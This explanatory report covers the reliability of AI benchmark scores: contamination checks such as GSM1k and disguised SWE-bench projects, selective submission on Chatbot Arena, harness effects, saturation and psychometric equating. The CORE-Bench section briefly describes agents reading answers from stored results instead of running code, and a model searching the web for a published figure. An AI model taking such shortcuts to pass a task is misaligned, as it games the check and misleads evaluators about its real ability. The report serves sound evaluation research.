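Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) warn in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* that the apparent size of the gap can depend on the passing mark or scale that researchers choose. Suppose scores on two tests follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a fifth of a standard deviation on both. The pass rate rises from 50% to 58% on the test whose passing mark is the initial average, but only from 16% to 21% on the test whose mark is one standard deviation higher.

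Critics also dispute how much the stakes matter. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dan Koretz's Big Con* argues that the test in Koretz's best-known early study, from the late 1980s, had no stakes. If so, scores can inflate even when no one is under pressure to raise them, as they can on AI benchmarks through accidental contamination.

### Calculating the excess gap

A model may do worse on a new test because it had memorised the old answers, trained on near copies of the old questions (such as the same problem with different names), or practised the old test's format. The new test may also just be harder. Evaluators can estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both tests to reference models that could not have seen the old one.

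| | Old test | New test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under examination | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| Reference models | 60% | 55% | 5 |

The excess gap is the model's fall minus the reference models' fall:

(80 − 65) − (60 − 55) = 10 points

This calculation assumes that the reference models hadn't seen the old test, that no model has seen the new one, and that the evaluator used the same harness, tools, budget and grading rules throughout. It also assumes that the extra difficulty lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which may not be true of models with different abilities. If the new test instead reduces every score by the same proportion, the expected score is 73.3% and the excess gap is 8.3 points. If it reduces the odds of success by the same factor, the expected score is 76.5% and the gap is 11.5 points. This choice matters less when the reference models'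 scores are close to the model's own.

Chance matters too. With 500 questions in each test and independent errors, the 95% margin around the 10-point gap is about 8 points.

Evaluators can't tell from an excess gap whether a model memorised the answers or trained on near copies. The gap may also not reflect the effect of practice with a format, because that practice helps just as much on a new test in the same format. Evaluators therefore learn more if they choose carefully what to change, for example by altering a condition in a familiar problem so that the usual answer becomes wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) did this with elementary problems in Chinese and found performance losses of over 50% in leading models of the time. A model that gives the old answer may be reciting it, or it may have taken the altered condition for a typing error.

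### GSM1k and grade-school arithmetic

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model.

The researchers checked in several ways whether the new set, GSM1k, was as hard as the old one, GSM8K. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, a group of 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's release, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is probably the weakest, because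 models of that generation solve so few of these problems that a difference in difficulty would hardly show.

The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on the old test. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models also did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need remembered answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, which favours the second explanation, because a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only its largest model.

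A model whose score dropped could still be able to reason. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, which suggests that its old score was somewhat too high but mostly reflected real ability.

### Remembered fixes in SWE-bench

Remembering an answer could help much more with a bug in a large code repository than with an arithmetic problem, because the agent first has to find the right file. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models a bug description and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas, no model exceeded 53%, according to the paper's main text.

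Some descriptions mention the file, so Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. Accuracy fell, but the gap between Verified and the other projects remained. The models may also just know the SWE-bench projects well, as an experienced contributor would, but that doesn't so easily explain why accuracy was lower on more recent issues from the same projects.

In another experiment, the models had to rewrite functions that the researchers had deleted from a file. The researchers measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also appeared in the published fix. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, at 34.9% for Verified tasks, compared with 18.2% for recent tasks from the same projects and 13.9% for tasks from other projects. When the models saw only the code just before a fix, they exactly reproduced at least one changed section for 12% to 32% of Verified tasks.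 This result is harder to interpret because some fixes change only a line or two, which a good programmer might guess, and there is no comparison with newer tasks.

Like OpenAI's questioning of models about Verified tasks, these experiments don't show how many points memory added to the scores. *RepoMirage* (2026) similarly criticizes the 76% figure because it doesn't come from agents solving the tasks. The paper looked at the tasks GPT-5 had solved and found that the model opened only one file in 53.8% of them. GPT-5 could have known the right file in advance, but it could also have found it from a clear error message or a good search.

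Developers acknowledge some memorisation in their own results. Ganhotra points to a note about evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra also cites a footnote in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, where the company reports that its checks flagged some tasks in three versions of SWE-bench.

### New coding tasks every month

Evaluators can keep adding tasks created after a model was trained, instead of writing one new test. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects recently fixed issues from GitHub, sets up a test environment for each and checks that the published fix passes the tests. The leaderboard records when each issue appeared and marks results that include issues older than the model. Every model runs five times in the same simple harness.

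The first comparison with SWE-bench Verified used tasks from March and April 2025. These are four of its seven models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |

Much of each fall may come from differences in how the tasks were chosen rather than from contamination. People screened the tasks in Verified, while software selected the new ones, some of which Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge may be unclear or unsolvable. If half the new tasks were impossible, that alone would halve every score.

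The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 make a more useful comparison because they are so close in ability. The March version led the December version by 4.5 points on Verified but trailed it by 0.6 on the new tasks, an excess gap of 5.1 points that a difference in difficulty can't easily explain. Greater exposure to SWE-bench could have caused the gap, but so could training that helped more with SWE-bench's 12 projects than with others. Chance is also possible, because the published margins cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks.

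SWE-rebench has continued to grow, and Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, describes 860 tasks in monthly groups. Scores from different months aren't directly comparable. The news site AI-Radar (2026), in its *SWE-rebench* article, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 tasks from January 2026 and GPT-5.2 at medium effort solved 51.0%. It gives their February scores, on 57 tasks, as 65.3% and 64.4%. Both models gained over 13 points in a month, although neither model had changed. The tasks were different, and according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, the organisers had also replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text.

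Comparing models within one month avoids this problem. To follow progress over several months, evaluators can rerun the older models on each new set or use equating, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty.

AI Productivity also suggests that contamination explains why the top six models were within 1.3 points of one another on Verified but almost six points apart on SWE-rebench. The difference is weak evidence of contamination. The leading models were close to the practical maximum on Verified, which would narrow the gaps between their scores even without contamination, and six points on SWE-rebench's 57 tasks is between three and four tasks.

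### Old tasks in disguise

A retest can also keep the old tasks and change how they look. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering functions and rewriting some of the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. They ran the existing tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and contained the bug. Before grading, the software converted the agent's changes back to the original names.

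| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |

Gemini's result covers only 300 tasks, chosen because they showed the strongest signs of memorisation, so its larger fall doesn't mean it relied on memory more than the others did. None of the four was among the leading models of September 2026.

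Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the scores of the three models that took the full test by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by 0 to 2.0. The agents also took many more steps in the disguised projects, mostly to find their way around. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch.

The disguise may also have made the tasks harder for anyone by removing informative names. A programmer can tell from "Query" that the code has something to do with a database, but not from "Ledger". Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 newer tasks that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen in training. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

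That result supports the memory explanation, but not conclusively. GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes on Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss that small. The number of steps the agent took is better evidence. It rose by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. If the disguise had simply made code harder to read, it should have slowed the agent on both.

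Not all of the lost points came from remembered answers. A model trained on a lot of Django code can navigate Django quickly, which is useful to anyone who works with Django. The disguise removes this advantage along with any memory of the fix, so the remaining score is a better guide to how the model would do on an unfamiliar private project.

### Practice with a type of task

Training a model on the type of task a benchmark contains can also raise its score, even if the training data includes none of the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task and considers it legitimate. The paper compares 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored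 about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the additional training, which suggests that the newer ones had already had a lot of similar training.

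Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for the MMLU result. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual method checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage under that method, but they had a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked the same questions with the answer options listed to choose from. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats.

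For GSM8K, it is less clear that the models learned only a format, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can also teach some mathematics. The experiment shows that the newer models' lead can come from training on relevant tasks, but a user who needs help with arithmetic may not care where the skill came from. The source matters more to someone who treats the rise in scores as evidence of better general reasoning. The experiment covered models of up to 70 billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how much of the later progress has the same cause.

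A retest like GSM1k can't detect score gains from practice with word problems, because the practice helps equally on old and new problems. Evaluators can detect these gains by giving every model the same practice before testing, but only if they can train the models, which usually rules out commercial ones.

### Statistical tests for contamination

Some tests check for contamination without new questions. One uses the order of the questions in the published file. A model that wasn't trained on the file should have no tendency to assign that order a higher probability than other orders. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole text in the published order and in, say, 99 random orders. Without contamination, the published order would have the highest probability only 1% of the time.

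This test can miss contamination if the model saw the questions separately or in a different order. It can also give a false alarm if the questions were published in a meaningful order, such as with related questions next to each other.

A likelihood test checks whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to generate the text of GSM8K also tended to have a larger gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), with clear exceptions. A model may also assign high probability to a question because its wording is ordinary, so a high likelihood means little unless it is compared with the likelihood of similar questions that the model can't have seen.

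Both tests need probabilities that commercial providers usually don't reveal. An evaluator can still compare a model's output with the published answer, but as Liang and colleagues point out, any correct patch will share some text with the published one. Their experiment included recent tasks, which helped show how much overlap to expect without memorisation.

Developers can search their training data directly, which outsiders can't. But a search for matching text misses paraphrased questions, and *BAITBENCH* notes that answers can also enter training data through other datasets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions, looking for identical passages, near duplicates and similar meaning. The check left out the reference answers, so it would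 not catch an answer that appeared without its question. It also covered only the new training tasks, not the data the original model was trained on.

Near copies of test problems in a model's training data may raise scores a good deal. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found a performance gap of 32% to 62.5% on two older coding benchmarks between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Common problems may also be easier, so similarity probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

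### Canary strings and private test sets

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can exclude any document containing it from their training data. If a model can reproduce the code anyway, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. The method protects against accidental training on the test, but it depends on the developer's cooperation and fails when someone copies the questions without the code. A model may also have been trained on the test without being able to reproduce the code.

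Keeping the questions private gives stronger protection, but testing a commercial model still means sending them to its provider. Zhang and colleagues thought providers were unlikely to train on such requests, but kept a few extra problems out of GSM1k in case they were wrong. They also promised to publish all of GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%, which would let outsiders check the questions.

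Until then, readers have to trust that a private test is sound. The auditors of SWE-Bench Pro found hundreds of faulty tasks because they could read the tasks. Ganhotra reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on OpenAI's internal coding benchmark and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but nobody outside OpenAI can read that benchmark's tasks to check them.

A private test set can also become less reliable without anyone seeing a question, because every published score reveals a little about the answers. For example, someone could submit 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half would score slightly above 50% by luck. If the person kept those, reversed every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and then chose the majority answer to each question, the combined answers would score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any new one.

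Few developers would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps only the harness changes that raise its private score is using the same kind of information. Evaluators can slow the process by limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores they report. They can also keep a second private set for the final result and give no feedback on it during development.

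## What leaderboard records show about selective submission and saturation

A developer can raise a published score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Outsiders rarely see this, but public leaderboards sometimes contain enough data to reveal it. A leaderboard that has run for years also holds results from hundreds of systems, so researchers can see how much a single model's scores vary and how close the top scores are. They usually can't tell why one entry beat another, because each team chose its own model, harness and level of effort.

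### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena or Arena, is a leaderboard based on votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On Arena's scale, a model rated 17 points above another should win about 52% of their contests.

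In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had an Arena rating of 1417, according to a passage quoted on the blog thezvi. That put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that this was a variant optimised for conversation, not the version Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. They then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

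The drop of 30 places shows that readers may not know which model a score describes. It doesn't show how much a change in measurement can move a score, because the two ranks belong to different models. The drop may also make the gap between the two models look larger than it was, since the differences between models' ratings were often marginal, according to The Decoder.

### The best of several variants

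Selective submission can raise a score even when the published model is the one that was tested. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants whose scores differ only by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the expected best score is:

mean + 1.54*s*

The multiplier is 0.56 for two variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50, so the first few variants provide most of the gain. If *s* is 10 points, publishing the best of ten variants adds about 15 points without any improvement in the model.

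Variants usually differ in ability too, in which case part of the gain is real. If ability and chance each contribute a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of ten variants should score about 22 points above the mean. On average, half of that lead reflects ability, and the other half would disappear in a retest.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let developers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the result for the model they chose to release. A sample of 5,800 contests from January to March 2025 included 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. The public record doesn't show whether the experimental Maverick was the best of Meta's 27.

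To see how much chance could affect a rating, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of the researchers work. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants should score about 22 points above their average.

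### Arena's reply

Arena replied that the two copies' intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

Arena had a stronger objection to the claimed size of the effect. It says Singh and colleagues arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in their simulation of private testing. They reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the formula above, these gains require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, so they can't both describe the same simulation. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes arrive. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible with so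 many votes.

New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from chance. The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which got ratings of 1097 and 1059. If some of that difference is real, a developer that releases the higher-rated version will keep part of the advantage. Arena considers this a benefit of testing, since it helps developers find their best model. But the version Arena's voters prefer may not be better at other work, as the chat-optimised Maverick illustrates.

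The two sides also disagree about whether every developer had the same opportunity to test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. Arena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Counts of private variants can't settle the question, because a laboratory that submitted none may have had none to test.

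In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that developers could still test dozens of models and hide all the lower scores. Arena later announced that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. The label should help readers discount launch-day scores, but the ten-model threshold is generous, because testing ten equally good variants already gives a developer about two thirds of the expected score gain from testing 50.

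Private testing also gives developers prompts and votes to learn from. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, replacing 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judging model instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can help on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how many rating points that training would add on Arena itself.

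### One model across many SWE-bench entries

The maintainers of SWE-bench publish each entry's result on every task, which allows closer analysis. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. Among models submitted with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 15.6 points, while the top thirty submissions were all within 8.8 points of one another.

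Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest range of scores. With nine harnesses, it solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. Five combinations of model and harness appeared more than once, and their scores had a median range of 5.4 points. Some of that variation has causes other than chance. EPAM's harness solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because its developers changed it between submissions.

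The 15.6-point median is much larger than the differences of a few points in most controlled comparisons of coding harnesses, partly because those studies usually compare only two or three harnesses and a range tends to grow with the number compared. If harness scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst is 2.97 standard deviations for nine harnesses and 1.13 for two.

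Besides the harness, teams could choose their own budgets, tools and number of candidate patches, most of which a controlled study keeps the same. Harnesses from 2023 and 2024 were also probably less well developed than those in recent experiments. Only 46% of the submissions had a single usable model label, and some labels left out the version date. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so if the researchers grouped them together, some of the 29.8 points came from the model rather than the harness.

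The 15.6 points therefore measure how much published scores for one model vary, not how much a team would gain by switching harnesses. A fixed correction for each harness wouldn't make the models comparable either, because the differences between harnesses depend on the model. EPAM's harness solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet, and its ranking against Agentless, another harness, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

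Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, found the same median gap, 15.6 points, across 64 pairs of results from nine benchmarks. This match is weaker support than it seems because some of the data comes from the same SWE-bench submissions. For these, Donahue compared each model's lowest-scoring system with its highest, which gives the largest possible gap. Another 36 pairs compared a harness designed for the benchmark with a generic one, and the specialised harness scored higher in 34 of them. Donahue also draws conclusions for investors from these gaps, but those conclusions would need support from controlled experiments.

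### Launch tables assembled from different sources

Developers often publish a table comparing a new model with its competitors, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did within a few days in September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares their tables and methodology notes. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the developers reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores don't come from one controlled test, so they don't reliably rank the models.

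According to Marie's description of Google's methodology note, the competitors' DeepSWE scores come from a public leaderboard run by the company DataCurve, their Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores come from that benchmark's own leaderboard, and most of their other scores are their own figures. For example, Google copied Opus 5's 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement, whereas Meta's table lists 68.3% for the same model.

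OpenAI's table appears to use a different source for Terminal-Bench 4.0, because its figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5 match Anthropic's measurements. Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 10.3 points in those measurements but by 7.3 on the public leaderboard.

Mixing the tables can reverse a ranking. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol in both Anthropic's table (26.9% to 19.6%) and Meta's (50.3% to 46.7%). But a reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would see Sol almost 20 points ahead. Marie suspects the tables differ in benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring, but can't tell which.

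Marie does not object to reusing published scores when the source is clear and the conditions match. The comparison is unfair if a developer runs its own model with the newest harness and highest effort but uses older or lower-effort results for competitors. Clear labels help readers notice this. In their results for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues list Kimi K3 at 97.5% with maximum effort in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-6 Astra at 96.9% with high effort in Codex. Because the harness and effort differ as well as the model, readers can't tell from the 0.6-point gap which model is better.

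### Rankings near the ceiling

As scores approach the practical maximum, a few tasks can decide the ranking. In the SWE-bench Verified records that Liu and colleagues analysed, two submissions share first place with 396 of 500 tasks solved (79.2%). Each solved 18 tasks that the other did not. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their scores differ only on the remaining 164.

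The researchers tested all 29 pairs of neighbouring entries in the top thirty and found no statistically significant differences. The thirty systems may still differ in quality, since many entries further apart in the ranking differed significantly, although most of those differences lost significance after correction for the number of comparisons. On the original benchmark's full set of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged much more widely, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

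Removing the tasks on which the leading models all get the same result can make a benchmark appear to separate them better without adding any information. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that distinguished at least some of the top twenty models, the spread of scores among the top thirty rose from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the differences between neighbouring models were still not significant.

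On SWE-Bench Pro V2, which has 642 tasks, a system that scores 97% fails about 19 of them. The standard error, a measure of the variation expected from chance, is:

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 642) = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is therefore about 1.3 points either way, or eight to nine tasks. Six remaining faulty tasks would make up less than 1% of the benchmark but could account for almost a third of the system's failures.

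Real improvements also become harder to detect as scores approach 100%. If the two results are independent, halving the failure rate from 30% to 15% raises the score by 15 points, more than six times the standard error of the difference, while halving it from 3% to 1.5% raises the score by 1.5 points, less than twice the standard error. The second improvement could matter just as much to a user who has to fix every failure, but one run of this benchmark often wouldn't be enough to detect it.

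Dan and colleagues also publish results for a Hard split of 51 tasks, on which systems score between 52.9% and 98.0%. The split distinguishes the lower-scoring systems more clearly, but it still doesn't separate the four best. Tasks qualified if at least two of five model families failed them, which could bias the comparison if the same runs also supplied the published scores. A system that had failed some of these tasks by bad luck would look worse than it is, so scores from new runs would be fairer.

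### What CORE-Bench's maintainers found

CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, became saturated after a change of harness. Donahue reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's original harness, and 77.8% with Claude Code. The researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted a Claude Code harness whose score was close to the maximum after a few grading errors were corrected by hand.

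*Life After Benchmark Saturation* describes how the maintainers then examined the agents' logs. They found 15 task errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. In some of the tasks with shortcuts, an agent could read the answer from results already stored in the files instead of running the code. These faults had been hard to find earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. The errors could make scores too low, and the shortcuts could make them too high.

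The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new, and is still saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, and several other systems missed only one. The leading systems were also statistically indistinguishable on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The high scores therefore don't depend only on the known shortcuts or the original research fields.

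The repair greatly changed the apparent effect of the harness. Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent on the old version, but only 7.6 points (three tasks) higher on the new one. Opus 4.6 scored 7.7 points higher in CORE-Agent. These comparisons don't isolate the harness's effect, because the Claude runs in Claude Code used reasoning and those in CORE-Agent did not.

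GPT-5.4 still scored much lower in CORE-Agent (51.3%) than in OpenAI's Codex (94.9%). Much of the gap came from runs where CORE-Agent gave up on the paper's original code and tried to read the answer from an image. Such readings were right about half the time, compared with 93% when the code had run cleanly. Some of the gap may also come from faulty setup. In one CORE-Agent task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment, while Opus 4.6 repaired the links and solved the task.

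### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks and judged 29 to have high or very high saturation. Their index compares the gap *d* between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error *SE* of that gap:

saturation = exp(−(*d*/*SE*)²)

The index is 1 when the five leaders have equal scores and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high.

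The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is a rough estimate, because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, so the researchers replace the number of questions with its square root, which makes the standard error larger. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the best score is 99.4% and the fifth-best is 95.6%, this gives a saturation index of about 0.47, in the moderate range. Using all 642 tasks would make the index practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for their 60 benchmarks, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five.

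The index also measures only how close the leaders' scores are to one another. Five systems that all scored 30% would get an index of 1, although most of the benchmark would remain unsolved. The researchers call this stagnation and acknowledge that their data can't always distinguish it from saturation.

The study provides limited evidence about how fast benchmarks saturate. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The study also compared different benchmarks at one time, whereas measuring speed would require following each benchmark and recording when its leading models' scores became indistinguishable. Keeping the test private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

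Even a record of one benchmark over time can mislead if the benchmark's tasks change. For example, GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on FrontierMath Tier 4 before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark and 72.5% afterwards. If a newer model scored a hypothetical 95% on the corrected version, it would be about 60 points above GPT-5.5's old score but only 22.5 points above its score on the same problems. The remaining difference of about 37.5 points would come from the correction and any other differences between GPT-5.5's two tests.

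### Uses for a saturated benchmark

Developers often replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. The harder benchmark is useful for comparing the strongest models, but a company may still want the saturated one to check whether a cheaper model can do the same job. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 97.4% of the CORE-Bench tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

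Systems with equal scores may also fail in different ways. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode harnesses, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Repeated runs showed how consistent systems were and whether they could recognise their own mistakes. Five OpenAI models in Codex solved 93% of the tasks on average but reported average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance.

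The maintainers also tested whether an agent helps people reproduce research. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without GPT-5.4 in Codex, and took 2.11 times as long without it. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none with it did. But the sample was small, and the participants had co-written the study and knew when they had the agent's help.

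Dan and colleagues suggest using a saturated benchmark to check software updates. If the new version of an agent fails a task that every recent system solves, its developers should look for a fault in the update. Dan and colleagues also point out that many deployed systems are smaller or cheaper than the leading models and still score well below the maximum.

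## Statistical methods for comparing scores across changed tests

When a benchmark's maintainers change its harness, tasks or grader, the old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. School examiners have the same problem when they write new questions every year but still want to know whether pupils have improved. Psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, has methods for checking whether two versions of a test measure the same thing and for converting scores between them. But researchers developed these methods for exams with thousands of pupils. An AI benchmark may have results from only a handful of models under both versions, so the estimates are much rougher.

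### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if systems of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whatever the test condition. With *S* for the score, θ for ability and *c* for the condition, such as the harness or the language of the questions:

P(*S* | θ, *c*) = P(*S* | θ)

By this definition, a new harness that raises every model's score breaks invariance. An evaluator can correct for the harness with one number if it helps every model equally, but correction is much harder if the effect varies by model or task.

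Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers estimate it with item response theory, a family of statistical models. In the simplest one, a system's chance *p* of solving a task depends only on its ability and the task's difficulty *b*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*

The left side is the log-odds of success, also called the logit. It is 0 at a 50% chance, 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%. Raising the log-odds by 1.1 therefore adds 25 points to a score of 50% but only 15 points to a score of 75%.

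*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we can't assume invariance even between two models that take the same test, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. Two models could both score 80% on MMLU although only one had been trained on similar questions. The paper accepts that such scores are useful for ranking models but objects to treating them as measurements of an underlying ability.

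### Comparing results task by task

Invariance can fail on single tasks. A task shows differential item functioning if systems of equal ability have different chances of solving it, depending on their group or the test condition. Researchers have to match the systems on ability before comparing their results on the task, because one group may be more able than the other.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, compares 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones. The closed models passed 77.6% of the items on average, and the open-weight models passed 50.7%. The closed models may simply be better at refusing harmful requests, so this gap doesn't show that any item is faulty. The audit therefore matches models by their estimated ability to refuse and looks for items on which closed and open-weight models still differ. Results on those items depend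 on something other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

An evaluator can use the same idea to investigate a change in test conditions. Suppose a new harness raises the average score on 100 tasks from 60% to 64%. If scores rose slightly on most tasks, the harness probably helps in a general way, for example by giving the model better memory. If scores on five tasks rose from 10% to 90% and the rest stayed the same, the average would also rise by 4 points, but those five tasks would need a closer look. The new harness might provide a software package that they require, or a file that contains the answers.

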